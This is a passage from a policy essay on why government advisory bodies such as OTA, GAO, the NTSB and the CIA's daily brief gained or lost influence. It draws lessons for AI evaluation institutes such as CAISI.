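The first explanation is that OTA was too slow. A full assessment could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that reports too often appeared well after Congress had decided. As its defenders point out, OTA also gave briefings, testimony and short memoranda along the way, but Walker's complaint was common even among OTA's supporters.

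Another explanation is that Republicans thought OTA was biased. The worst quarrel was over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 OTA published a sceptical study of the plan by the physicist Ashton Carter. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, charged in a paper that at least one OTA division had put discrediting the plan ahead of balance. OTA's director sent the study to three reviewers, who advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence as well. Yet in the same paper, Heritage called OTA's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies. In the theory's terms, OTA had kept much of its credibility with these readers but was losing their trust in its fairness. It may have had no way to keep both, because a finding that a weapon won't work is bound to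 look partisan to people who have campaigned for it.

The third explanation is that cutting OTA was a convenient symbol for the new majority, which had promised to shrink government and wanted to start with Congress itself. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while OTA's fate was still undecided, reports that the Senate Republican Policy Committee wanted to save money and thought the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. The saving was about $22 million in a federal budget of roughly $1.5 trillion. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill in the House, admitted to the House that OTA "has done a good job" but argued that it duplicated other agencies.

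Slowness and bias alone can't explain why OTA closed when it did. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat, was already passing on complaints that OTA duplicated other agencies' studies and that its reports gathered dust in a warehouse. Congress heard such complaints for the next 16 years and kept raising OTA's budget. Then control of Congress changed, which fits both partisan distrust and a symbolic cut. Two facts favour the symbolic cut. Congress also reduced its audit agency's budget by about a quarter in those years, so OTA wasn't the only target, and some Republicans tried to save OTA's work. Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service, with the support of Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that such a merger would harm the Research Service, and the final law closed OTA without one.

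*The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), by the political scientist Bruce Bimber, attributes OTA's neutrality to the number of groups it answered to. Experts who work for one president gain by supporting that president's programme. OTA worked for two chambers, two parties and dozens of committees, and any of them might control its budget after the next election. Its safest course was to help everyone a little and endorse no one, a survival strategy that worked for two decades.

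OTA had many satisfied readers, but the strategy probably left it with too little support when Congress voted on the budget. Members who had won an argument with OTA's help could seldom point to a sentence in which OTA agreed with them. The committee chairs who valued OTA most had just lost their positions, and their successors had commissioned few of the studies then under way.

The claim that OTA duplicated other bodies' work fits poorly with what happened after it closed. Congress at first requested more studies from the National Academies, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. The audit agency began doing technology assessments in 2002 and had produced 16 by 2019. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so the office still exists in law. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final budget left the money out.

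### The President's Science Advisory Committee

The President's Science Advisory Committee had only one client, the president, and its history fits Bimber's argument about such bodies. The Congressional Research Service dates the committee to 1956, but most histories date its real beginning to November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. President Eisenhower then moved an existing group of advisers into the White House under James Killian, the president of MIT. The members were mostly university scientists who served part-time.

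The armed services and their contractors were bringing Eisenhower alarming claims about Soviet missiles, along with expensive plans for matching them. He couldn't judge the physics himself, but the committee's scientists could, and they weren't selling weapons. They also advised him on whether monitors could detect secret nuclear tests and on setting up a civilian space agency. Their advice was highly relevant, he trusted their technical judgement, and he believed they were on his side, or at least not on anyone else's.

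By Nixon's time all of these except the technical judgement had weakened. The Pentagon had built up its own analysts, so the president needed outside ones less. Many university scientists opposed the Vietnam War. Then members of the committee began to disagree with Nixon in public. Several current and former advisers opposed his anti-ballistic missile system. In 1970 Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee who had led a government review of the planned supersonic airliner, testified to Congress against the aircraft while the administration was seeking money for it.

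Garwin considered himself a citizen with relevant knowledge, but the White House thought he was an adviser working for the other side. Congress cancelled the airliner in 1971. If his testimony helped, the committee's expertise was gaining influence in Congress while losing it with the president. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973 and gave the title of science adviser to the director of the National Science Foundation, who already had a full-time job.

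The usual explanation for Nixon's removal of his White House science advisers is their public dissent, and that is probably most of the reason. But Nixon was also reorganising the whole White House, and the plan that eliminated its science office also abolished the offices for emergency planning and space policy. As with OTA, leaders found it easiest to remove a body they distrusted while they were cutting others. Congress restored a White House science office by law in 1976, and later presidents have had their own science councils.

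### Recommendations that someone has to answer

Two other American bodies have lasted much longer without the power to enforce their recommendations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), founded in 1967, investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It can't ground an aircraft or change a rule, which is the job of regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), founded in 1921, audits federal programmes for Congress and took over some of OTA's work.

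Both turn findings into recommendations addressed to specific organisations. If pilots misread an instrument before a crash, the NTSB uses its final report to ask a named organisation for a particular change, such as requiring a different display. When the recommendation goes to the Transportation Department, the secretary has 90 days by law to reply in writing, saying whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none of it, and giving reasons for any refusal. The board publishes the correspondence and grades the response as acceptable or unacceptable. An official can still refuse, but has to sign the refusal, and reporters will find it if another plane crashes for the same reason.

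GAO's procedure is similar. Agency heads must write to Congress about what they have done with its recommendations, and GAO publicly tracks each recommendation until it is closed. GAO also writes to department heads about the most important open ones. Its *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025 counts 31 such letters, along with the first ones to chief financial officers and chief information officers.

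The NTSB has long said that a little over 80% of its recommendations are accepted. More detailed figures are available for GAO, and those below come from its own reports and from accounts of its letters by NASA Watch, Legis1 and HSToday, in *GAO: DHS Faces 39 Priority Recommendations*.

| GAO recommendations | Carried out |
|---|---|
| All agencies, five years after GAO made them | 77% |
| NASA, same measure | 72% |
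| Defense Department, same measure | 67% |
| Homeland Security, priority recommendations, May 2025 to July 2026 | 5 of 39 |
| NASA, priority recommendations, August 2025 to July 2026 | None |
| Overlap and duplication in federal programmes, since 2011 | 72% fully, 5% partly |

The government-wide rate was 70% a year earlier. GAO used to count what agencies had done after four years, but in 2025 it switched to five. It estimates that the extra year adds about four percentage points, so the change in method accounts for more than half of the rise. GAO's target was 80%.

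The figures for priority recommendations are low partly because GAO chooses them from those that agencies have left open, after the easy ones have already been carried out. Still, the figures show that a department can carry out most of GAO's recommendations over five years and leave many of the important ones undone.

GAO takes a similar but milder approach with Congress itself, which it has asked to consider more than 1,150 matters since 2000. Nearly 80% have closed, but that includes matters that events have overtaken as well as those that were carried out.

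By contrast, CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave scores and comparisons but didn't ask any named official to act, so no official had to accept or refuse a recommendation. CAISI could address the hijacking result to the General Services Administration, recommend a hijacking test before any agency buys an email assistant, and publish the agency's reply. This would take no new power over developers, though requiring a reply would take a White House order or a law. It would also draw CAISI into disputes about purchasing, and companies that volunteer for testing might be less willing to cooperate if the results could lead to recommendations against their own products. The NTSB has less of this problem because an airline can't decline to have its crash investigated.

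### Why an acceptance rate doesn't measure influence

An agency may accept a recommendation because it had already decided to do the same thing. GAO lists the 2025 tax and spending law among its legislative results and says its work contributed to new limits on how states use taxes on hospitals and other care providers to fund Medicaid. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the limits would save $191 billion over ten years. GAO probably supplied some of the arguments, but Republicans were looking for large savings to offset tax cuts and might well have found these savings without GAO's work.

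GAO's work on the Navy's new frigate is much better evidence of influence than a general claim to have contributed. In May 2024 GAO reported that the Navy had started building the first ship before finishing the design, which had delayed the first six. In July it gave congressional staff a fact sheet on whether the Navy could realistically buy a seventh in the coming year. The following March, Congress cut the Navy's request by the price of one ship, about $1 billion. The advice was specific and came before the decision, which matched it. This isn't proof, because anyone could see that the ships were late, and Congress might have made the cut without GAO's advice.

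The acceptance rate leaves out cases like the frigate. GAO counts that money among its financial benefits, but the rate covers only formal recommendations, and 38% of its 2025 reports contained none. GAO also claims about $4 billion in savings from classified oral briefings on a single Pentagon programme. A body that never recommended anything could have considerable influence with an acceptance rate of zero. OTA was in that position, so nobody can say what share of its advice Congress took.

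The timing of the count also distorts the rate. In 2016 GAO found that people with student loans, especially on the West Coast, had trouble reaching call centres during opening hours. It recommended a minimum standard for those hours. The Education Department adopted one eight years later, in October 2024, so a count taken after five years would have recorded the recommendation as a failure.

The NTSB's longest campaign was for automatic train braking. The board began asking for such systems around 1970, after a head-on collision in Connecticut. Congress required them in 2008, weeks after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. The crash could be credited for the law, since decades of recommendations hadn't been enough, but so could the board, because Congress already had a worked-out remedy when it decided to act. I think it's easy to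 undervalue the board's contribution, which can't be expressed as a percentage.

Publishing an acceptance rate can also change what a body recommends. An auditor with a target of 80% has a reason to ask for changes that agencies will accept, such as a new plan or a revised guide. There is no good evidence that GAO does this, but an AI institute that advertised its acceptance rate would have the same incentive, and could most easily reach 100% by asking developers to do what they already planned.

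### What the cases share

All four bodies had strong technical reputations, so credibility doesn't explain why some lasted and others didn't. The power to obtain information doesn't explain it either. OTA didn't last, even though its board could issue subpoenas and federal agencies had to give it data when it asked.

The bodies that survived had a recurring task. Plane crashes and overspending on programmes have to be explained whichever party is in power. GAO also had many clients. It worked for 90% of the full committees of Congress in fiscal 2025 and, as GAO reported in November 2026, for 93% in fiscal 2026. Critics of OTA complained that it answered mainly to its board, and the science committee answered only to the president. When he stopped wanting its advice, nobody else in the White House could prevent its closure.

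This fits the theory of relevance, credibility and fairness reasonably well, but an audience can find a report relevant, credible and fair and still not need the body that produced it. Packard, for example, praised OTA's staff as he closed their office. For the AI institutes, which depend on annual budgets, good reviews from officials may offer less protection than routine work that is essential to another agency.

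Four well-known cases can't establish much about causes, however. GAO has about 3,500 staff and costs more than $900 million a year, while OTA had 143 staff and a $21 million budget, and size alone might explain why Congress trimmed GAO but closed OTA. The cases are also famous because of how they ended, and historians have written far less about advisory offices that lasted for decades while nobody read their reports. Studying those offices would show whether a steady task and a bipartisan board are enough. Survival is also a poor measure of influence, since the science committee may have had more effect on policy in Eisenhower's last three years than many permanent offices have had in thirty.

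Hindsight also makes the theory look stronger than it is. After Congress closed OTA, old complaints about its slowness or bias looked like causes of the closure. If Houghton's amendment had become law, historians might now credit OTA's bipartisan board with saving its work.

A better test would compare recommendations from a single body. The NTSB sends some to the Transportation Department, which must reply within 90 days, and others to companies and trade associations, which have no such duty. If the department adopted similar recommendations more often, that would be some evidence that the duty to reply matters. This comparison would draw on thousands of recommendations instead of four institutions, but it wouldn't settle the question, because a federal department and an airline differ in many other ways.

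## Does direct access to senior officials make advice more likely to be acted on?

Eisenhower's science advisers had direct access, meaning they could brief a senior decision-maker without going through other offices. Intelligence services have debated the benefits and drawbacks of such access for more than 75 years, and most of the useful evidence comes from them. It suggests that access helps leaders hear and understand advice, but whether they follow it seems to depend more on what they have already promised in public.

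### What access does for a finding

Suppose a minister asks an AI institute how good a new model is at hacking. An evaluator who sees only the written request will reply with scores, but one who can talk to the minister may learn that the minister is deciding whether to warn hospitals before the weekend. A useful answer would then describe how well the model can attack old, badly defended networks, and its ranking against other models would hardly matter.

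Direct access also lets an evaluator describe a result to a minister weeks before it gets through review and clearance. The evaluator can see how the minister interprets a number and correct mistakes immediately, for example if the minister treats Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts as a precise 10% risk.

But an evaluator who wants to be invited back to brief a minister has a reason to soften his next finding. Without lying, he might start with the reassuring result or leave out a concern that didn't interest the minister last time. His colleagues may never know, because nobody publishes the conversation.

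Access can also tie an institute to one minister. The opposition then sees it as that minister's institute, and the next minister may want different advisers. Leaders can also stop meeting advisers whose advice is unwelcome. This makes the effect of access hard to study, since advisers with access will look influential partly because leaders keep the ones they agree with.

### Kent, Kendall and Gates

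Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had worked in American intelligence during the Second World War, argued in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949) that analysts should be close enough to policymakers to know their needs, but not so close that the analysts lost their "objectivity and integrity of judgment". He feared that analysts who helped make a policy would start choosing facts to support it. But he thought too much distance was the greater danger, although people often remember him as wanting to keep analysts and policymakers strictly apart.

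Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had also worked in government intelligence, reviewed the book that year in the journal *World Politics*. He complained that Kent treated the future like a tape already printed inside a machine, which the analyst only had to read out. American decisions would change what happened, so a president facing a crisis abroad needs to know which parts of it he can influence. Analysts can't tell him that if they keep away from American policy. Kendall also wanted analysts to write for the few politicians who make the final decisions, and thought Kent was too concerned with the planners below them.

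If an evaluator found that a model's safeguards fail, Kent would want them to report how often the safeguards fail and under what conditions. Kendall would also want them to explain how much the danger would shrink if the developer delayed the launch or hospitals fixed their systems first. Kendall's briefing would be more useful, but also much closer to recommending a policy.

Robert Gates brought something like Kendall's view into the CIA. He had worked on the National Security Council staff in the White House and seen how little its members used the agency's analysis. When he took charge of that analysis in 1982, he told his staff that too much of it was late or irrelevant, and he pushed them to learn policymakers' aims and timetables.

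When President George H. W. Bush nominated Robert Gates to run the CIA in 1991, former colleagues told the Senate that Gates had slanted analysis to suit his earlier boss, William Casey. One dispute was over whether Moscow was behind the 1981 attempt to kill the pope. Gates denied the charge, and the Senate confirmed him by 64 votes to 31. He then had a task force investigate politicisation, which means slanting an assessment to suit a policymaker. In a 1992 speech, he told analysts that more than half of the task force's survey respondents thought people slanted work to fit a manager's supposed views often enough to be a concern.

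The survey result is about managers inside the CIA, so it doesn't show that contact with politicians corrupts analysts. But Casey was a member of Reagan's cabinet and had strong views on policy. His access could affect the work of analysts who had no direct contact with the White House.

### Three CIA directors

John McCone ran the CIA under two presidents, which allows a rough comparison. In August 1962 he told Kennedy that the air-defence missiles arriving in Cuba were probably there to protect other missiles that could hit the United States. Kennedy didn't treat this as fact, but he ordered officials to plan for the possibility. In September the intelligence agencies judged such a deployment unlikely in a formal estimate. A spy plane photographed the missile sites in October.

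McCone's access seems to have helped in this case, but he had given Kennedy his own hunch, which his analysts did not share. If he had been wrong, his access would have let him pass on an error that they had avoided. The head of an AI institute who briefs ministers alone could also pass on a personal hunch, and the ministers might not realise that they were hearing one person's opinion.

CIA director John McCone saw President Johnson often at first and then much less. In April 1965 he warned that sending Americans into ground combat without much heavier bombing of North Vietnam would leave them stuck in a jungle war they couldn't win. Johnson sent the troops, kept the bombing limited and replaced McCone that month. McCone's loss of access might explain why Johnson didn't act on the warning. But Johnson may also have stopped seeing McCone because he disliked what he heard, in which case more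 meetings wouldn't have helped.

James Woolsey, Clinton's first CIA director, had almost no private meetings with the president in his two years in the job. His isolation made it harder to get the agency's views across, but the FBI's 1994 arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had been spying for Moscow, would have weakened any director.

George Tenet, by contrast, had regular access to President George W. Bush. Clinton appointed him in 1997, Bush kept him on, and he joined Bush's intelligence briefing most mornings. In October 2002 he telephoned the deputy national security adviser to object to a claim about Iraq seeking uranium in Africa, and the White House removed it from a speech. A similar claim appeared in the State of the Union address the following January. Tenet later said he hadn't read the draft. His access let him correct a mistake when he was paying attention, but it didn't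 replace a routine check of the president's speeches. It also didn't prevent the agency's badly wrong 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

The experiences of Woolsey, and of McCone in 1965, show that a director without access has trouble being heard. Kennedy's response to McCone and the October 2002 speech show that a director with access can change what officials do. But these are famous episodes involving very different presidents, and they can't show how often access makes a difference.

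### An office that depended on its patrons

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment kept its access for much longer than any of these directors did. It compared American military strength with that of rivals and looked 20 to 30 years ahead. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger effectively designed the office, which opened in 1973, and chose Andrew Marshall, a strategist from the RAND Corporation, to run it. Marshall ran it until 2015, under a dozen defense secretaries. The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025).

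CNAS credits the office with anticipating China's military challenge decades in advance. That may be right, but CNAS was defending the office after its closure, and outsiders can't count the office's failed forecasts because much of its work is secret.

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported that the office's influence often depended on the secretary's priorities and relationship with its director. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s. A few years earlier, Secretary William Cohen had tried to move the office to the National Defense University, but Marshall's admirers in Congress and elsewhere helped him stop the move. So the office's other supporters could protect it from a secretary who didn't value it.

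Direct access to senior officials didn't protect the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in 2025. On 13 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed. His memo reassigned its civilian staff, returned its military staff to their services and cancelled its contracts (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assesment*, 2025). The Pentagon's spokesman said the department would rebuild the office to fit its strategic priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025).

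Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had complained for years about the office's spending, welcomed the closure. His complaints covered its contracts with Stefan Halper, an academic who had also been an FBI source. In a statement quoted in The Federalist's *Hegseth guts Pentagon office that gifted lucrative contracts to famed Russia collusion* (2025), he accused the office of failing to strengthen national defence and said that closing it would save more than $20 million a year. An office that writes secret papers for one reader can't easily answer that criticism in public.

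Fifteen months later, the promised rebuilding had not produced an office of the same name. The Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2026), dated 24 June, lists Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". Other parts of the Pentagon may have taken over some of its work.

Access to senior officials is fragile. Hegseth closed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment with a memo, whereas ending funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took a vote in Congress. The Pentagon's office is still an odd example of this fragility, since it lasted more than 50 years, over twice as long as OTA, which had a bipartisan board.

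### What officials say about personal contact

Officials themselves say that contact with researchers matters. In a 2002 review, Simon Innvær and colleagues brought together 24 studies of how health policymakers used evidence, with 2,041 interviews in all. They counted how many of the studies mentioned each thing that helped or got in the way:

| Reported help | Studies | Reported obstacle | Studies |
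|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 13 | No personal contact | 11 |
| Timely, relevant research | 13 | Late or irrelevant research | 9 |
| Summaries with recommendations | 11 | Mutual mistrust | 8 |

Kathryn Oliver and colleagues updated the review in 2014 and found 145 new studies. Most were still about health, but some covered criminal justice, drugs and traffic. The most common complaints were that officials couldn't get good, relevant research or got it too late. Collaboration and better relationships were still among the remedies they suggested most often.

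These counts show how many studies mentioned a theme, so 13 studies out of 24 doesn't mean that contact worked 54% of the time. The interviews also relied on memory or asked about hypothetical situations. Officials may give too much credit to a professor they remember as helpful, and those who already wanted to use the research had more reason to call her. Oliver and colleagues noted that there was little data on what happened inside policy processes.

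Max Crowley and colleagues ran a better test in the US Congress, published in 2021. They randomly chose some congressional offices for a programme that connected them with researchers on child and family policy. Staff in those offices later rated research as more valuable for understanding issues than staff in the other offices did, and their bills made more use of research. This is good evidence that organised contact can change what legislators write. However, the researchers also received training and help, so an AI institute couldn't expect the same result from a meeting alone.

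### When access is not enough

In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost compared how governments in 152 countries connected their leaders with diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers from 1946 to 2015. He wanted to know which arrangements help leaders avoid starting international crises that don't get them what they want. States fell short of their goals in more than half of the crises they had started since the Second World War.

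Jost's main distinction is between access to the leader and access to other officials' information. The three common arrangements look like this:

| Arrangement | How information travels | One of Jost's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Officials reach the leader and can check one another's claims | China in 1962 |
| Siloed | Officials reach the leader but can't see or check what others report | Pakistan in 1999 |
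| Fragmented | The leader keeps officials out of decisions | China in 1969 |

In the book's introduction, *Why Study National Security Institutions?*, Jost explains that states with integrated arrangements were significantly less likely to start crises that failed than states with either of the other two types. The siloed states are the most relevant here because their officials had direct access. Pakistan's prime minister in 1999, Nawaz Sharif, could hear from his generals, diplomats and intelligence chiefs in a cabinet committee, but below that level they had few ways of sharing information. Sharif approved an incursion into Kashmir on the generals' advice, while the diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to tolerate it.

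The two Chinese cases involve the same leader. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost says Mao learned in spring 1962 that Taiwan might invade. He called in the military and the foreign ministry, and the discussion was fairly candid. The diplomats guessed that Washington wasn't behind the plan, so they asked the Americans through a channel in Warsaw. They got a clear reply, which Kennedy had personally approved, and Mao did not use the kind of force he had used in earlier crises.

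Distance from a leader can distort advice, as closeness can. By 1969 Mao had come to distrust his officials and had wrecked the ministries that advised him. He ordered an ambush of Soviet troops on the border, expecting Moscow to back down, but the Soviets escalated and made veiled nuclear threats. Some Chinese diplomats had privately doubted that the Soviet threat was so serious, but they had no safe way to tell him. Jost argues that officials in this position stop trying to find out what is true and instead try to work out what their leader believes.

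Jost thinks leaders accept worse information because well-informed officials can damage them politically. A leader will shut out officials he fears, especially if he cares mainly about domestic policy. Lyndon Johnson fits this account. He made many Vietnam decisions at small Tuesday lunches, but repeated war games inside the government had predicted that bombing would not stop North Vietnam from supporting the insurgency in the South. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 switched from one type of advisory arrangement to another, so an adviser may lose access while the leader is still in office.

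Jost's related studies point to the same conclusion. His dissertation, *Decision by Design* (2018), used earlier data on 857 decision-making and coordinating bodies and found that countries with stronger ones got into fewer crises of any kind. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* finds that the same explanation accounts for most of China's miscalculations between 1949 and 2012.

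This work has two serious weaknesses as evidence on whether access makes leaders follow advice. First, leaders choose their own arrangements, and a secure, careful leader may both consult widely and avoid reckless crises. Jost compares periods under the same leader, which helps account for personality, but Mao's political situation was also different in 1969. Second, Jost measured how crises turned out, not whether leaders followed advice, and a leader who rejects good advice can still get a good outcome by luck.

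In *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of the book, Mastro (2025) adds that officials often lack good information themselves, and that leaders may dismiss accurate information because it conflicts with their beliefs. Better access would not fix either problem.

If Jost's result carries over to AI, an institute should be wary of asking for private access to the minister. It would do better to brief the minister alongside the cybersecurity agency and the intelligence services, which can say whether real attackers could do what the model did in a test. Joint briefings would also make it harder for the institute's head to pass off a hunch as a finding.

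Even with direct access to senior officials, an AI evaluator has only some of an adviser's usual ways to influence them. *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, 2025) describes advisers who influence leaders by giving counsel, controlling the agenda and applying political pressure. An evaluator can give counsel, but an institute that applied political pressure would soon lose its claim to be neutral.

### When leaders bend intelligence

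The argument between Kent and Kendall assumes that closeness to policymakers puts an analyst's independence at risk. Rovner, in *Fixing the Facts*, puts more weight on domestic politics, arguing that leaders politicise intelligence when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy that important groups at home oppose. Intelligence persuades the public because it seems to come from neutral experts with secret knowledge, so a finding helps either the leader or his opponents, depending on whether it supports the policy. A leader who hasn't committed himself can ignore a finding he dislikes.

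In Rovner's Vietnam cases, the Johnson administration responded differently to unwelcome intelligence before and after the president had publicly committed himself. In June 1964, Sherman Kent's office told Johnson that losing South Vietnam probably wouldn't cause the rest of the region to fall quickly, which undercut a main argument for the war. Johnson had not yet publicly committed himself to escalation, and the White House ignored the paper without trying to change it. By 1967, he was telling a restless public that the war was going well. When CIA analysts counted far more enemy forces than the military did, officials pressed the agency to accept the military's lower count, and it did.

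A formal model supports part of this reasoning. *A model of public opinion management* (Patacconi and Vikander, 2014) shows that policymakers who justify decisions with an agency's findings may gain a reason to interfere with its work. In the model, keeping the findings secret is never best for citizens, but making the agency completely independent isn't always best either.

Events in 2025 provide a test of the argument in Rovner's 2011 book. That March, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport people his administration accused of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. He claimed in his proclamation that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. American intelligence agencies had concluded in February that it wasn't, and the *New York Times* soon reported their conclusion.

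Joe Kent (no relation to Sherman Kent), chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, then asked the National Intelligence Council for a new assessment. The council writes the agencies' joint assessments. In an email the *Times* later published, Kent asked for rewriting and more analysis so that the document was "not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president. The council's memo of 7 April still concluded that Maduro's government probably wasn't directing the gang, although FBI analysts thought some Venezuelan officials had helped its members reach the United States. The government released the memo in early May after a public-records request. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

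Gabbard's office gave a different account of the dismissals, saying that she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Officials told Fox News that whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias and of undermining the new administration, and that Langan-Riekhof also opposed Trump. If these claims were true, Gabbard was removing politicisation from the council. But her office did not publish the complaints, so outsiders can't judge them.

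The case fits Rovner's account well. Trump had committed himself in a public proclamation, civil-liberties groups were fighting the deportations in court, and the finding contradicted the legal argument for them. Joe Kent's email is the best evidence, because he wrote it before the dismissals and gave a political reason for wanting changes. He also asked for more analysis, which is a proper request from a superior, but analysts don't normally need to know whom a finding will embarrass. The timing of the dismissals is weaker evidence, since new administrations replace many senior officials.

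The April memo kept the February conclusion, so the attempt to change the finding failed. Any effect of the dismissals would come later, if analysts who remembered them wrote more cautiously. That would be much harder to detect, because a cautious memo looks the same whether its writer was frightened or unsure.

A second dismissal that year also fits Rovner's account. In June 2025, after Trump had said that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main nuclear sites, the press obtained an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the strikes had set back the country's nuclear programme by only months. Hegseth dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, in August. Officials cited a loss of confidence in him and gave no detailed reason. A proper test of Rovner's account would also need to count the officials who kept their jobs after unwelcome findings on subjects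 where the president had made no public commitment.

The council's leaders were not close to Trump, but they still got into trouble because their finding became public while he was relying on the opposite claim. An AI institute faces a similar risk once a minister cites its results in a political fight, even if the minister never meets its staff. CAISI's 2026 finding on DeepSeek's costs went against its 2025 one, and there is no sign that anyone was punished for it, but those costs weren't politically disputed in Washington. With the centre moving closer to the White House, a finding that undercut a disputed ban would be a harder test of whether its staff can publish unwelcome results without being punished.

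## How does classified intelligence reach leaders, and how often does it change decisions?

American intelligence agencies report to the president and cabinet through a fixed daily channel, and British ones report through a committee at the centre of government. CAISI and UK AISI have no such channel for their published reports, which compete for attention with everything else an official might read. Regular channels get intelligence to leaders, but they have been much less reliable at getting leaders to act on it.

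### The President's Daily Brief

The President's Daily Brief is a short classified digest for the president and a small group of senior officials. Its earliest predecessor was a daily summary that Truman received in 1946, according to the US government's *What is the PDB?*. In 1961 the White House was receiving too many overlapping intelligence papers, so Kennedy's military aide asked the CIA for a single one that would fit in a breast pocket.

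*First Callers* (Treverton, 2013), a study sponsored by the CIA, describes how the agency produced the brief in about 1995. Work began when the briefers came back from that morning's meetings and reported what officials had asked. The staff chose the next day's topics from those questions, new secret reporting and the newspapers, then found analysts to write the items. The CIA's director and its head of analysis reviewed a draft at about eight in the evening. Editors worked through the night, and from six in the morning the briefers carried the finished copies to their readers, some of whom read them in the car on the way to work. If a briefer couldn't answer a question, they brought the answer later that day or the next morning.

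These questions help keep the brief relevant, but they can also distort its coverage. If an official keeps asking about a subject, the brief includes more items on it, and after a month the subject may look more urgent than the evidence warrants.

Many officials valued the briefers at least as much as the document. In George W. Bush's second term, his staff added "deep dives", in which the analyst who knew a subject best discussed it with him, sometimes for half an hour or more. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had already complained that the president was discussing policy with intelligence briefers without the responsible cabinet members present. The White House eventually put the sessions on a schedule and invited those cabinet members.

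Each president decides how to use the President's Daily Brief and who else sees it. George H. W. Bush read it with a CIA officer every morning and let only about six other officials see it. Clinton stopped the oral briefings for a time and read the document when he could, and as many as two dozen officials received it. Lyndon Johnson wanted a single page to read in bed, and Nixon paid the brief little attention, according to the Heritage Foundation. In The Cipher Brief's *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief*, former presidential briefer Beth Sanner said CIA analysts still wrote most of it. In May 2025 Gabbard said she was moving its production from the CIA to her own office.

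Intelligence can reach a president without clearly changing his decisions. On the Saturday before the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, President George H. W. Bush's daily brief included a warning that a coup was very likely. Bush asked Robert Gates, then his deputy national security adviser, whether to take it seriously, and Gates said yes. Gates tells the story as an intelligence success, and the warning was a good one, but he doesn't describe anything Bush did differently because of it.

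The President's Daily Brief of 6 August 2001 had an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The 9/11 Commission found no sign that the president and his top advisers discussed the possibility of an al-Qaeda attack inside the country again before 11 September. The item gave no date for an attack and described no specific plot, so they had little to act on unless they asked for more.

### How the agencies write an estimate

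For bigger questions, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon, the agencies write a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint judgement. Best (2008), in *Intelligence Estimates*, a guide for Congress, and Treverton (2013), in *The 2007 NIE on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a CIA case study, describe the process:

1. A senior official or Congress requests an estimate, or the National Intelligence Council decides to write one.
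2. One of the council's specialists drafts the terms of reference, which set out the questions, the authors and the timetable, and the agencies comment on them.
3. One or more analysts, often from the CIA, write a draft, and the council criticises it.
4. Representatives of the agencies go through the text line by line, while the services that collected the intelligence check their sources.
5. The heads of the agencies approve the estimate, and it goes to the president, senior officials and the intelligence committees of Congress.

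The whole process normally takes at least several months. Participants can become bad-tempered during the line-by-line stage. At one session in the 1990s, an agency's representative demanded to know whom the council's editor represented.

An agency that still disagrees can have its view recorded in the text or a footnote. The 2007 estimate on Iran, for example, gave two views of when Iran could make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Most agencies thought it probably could do so sometime between 2010 and 2015, while the State Department's intelligence bureau thought 2013 was the earliest likely date.

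The agencies also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence. "Probably" means that something has a better than even chance of being true. "Moderate confidence" means that the sources are credible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, to justify more confidence. It does not mean "60% likely," though an official might read it that way.

Coordination has drawbacks. John McLaughlin, who had been in charge of estimates as a senior CIA official, told the 9/11 Commission that estimates took a long time to produce, that negotiation watered down their judgements and that their conclusions might repeat papers already in circulation. Other officials told the Commission that the process was worthwhile because it brought disagreements into the open.

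Estimates also traditionally leave out the details of American plans and forces, which can badly mislead a reader who has to vote on those plans. In late 1990, American intelligence agencies judged in other assessments that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. According to a CIA monograph that Best quotes, several senators voted against the war largely because of this forecast, including Sam Nunn, who chaired the armed services committee. The forecast was wrong, and the ground war was over in days. A former committee staff member complained that nobody had given the senators an assessment that compared American forces with Iraqi ones, or told them about the stealth aircraft. This is one of the clearer cases of intelligence changing votes.

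### Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee

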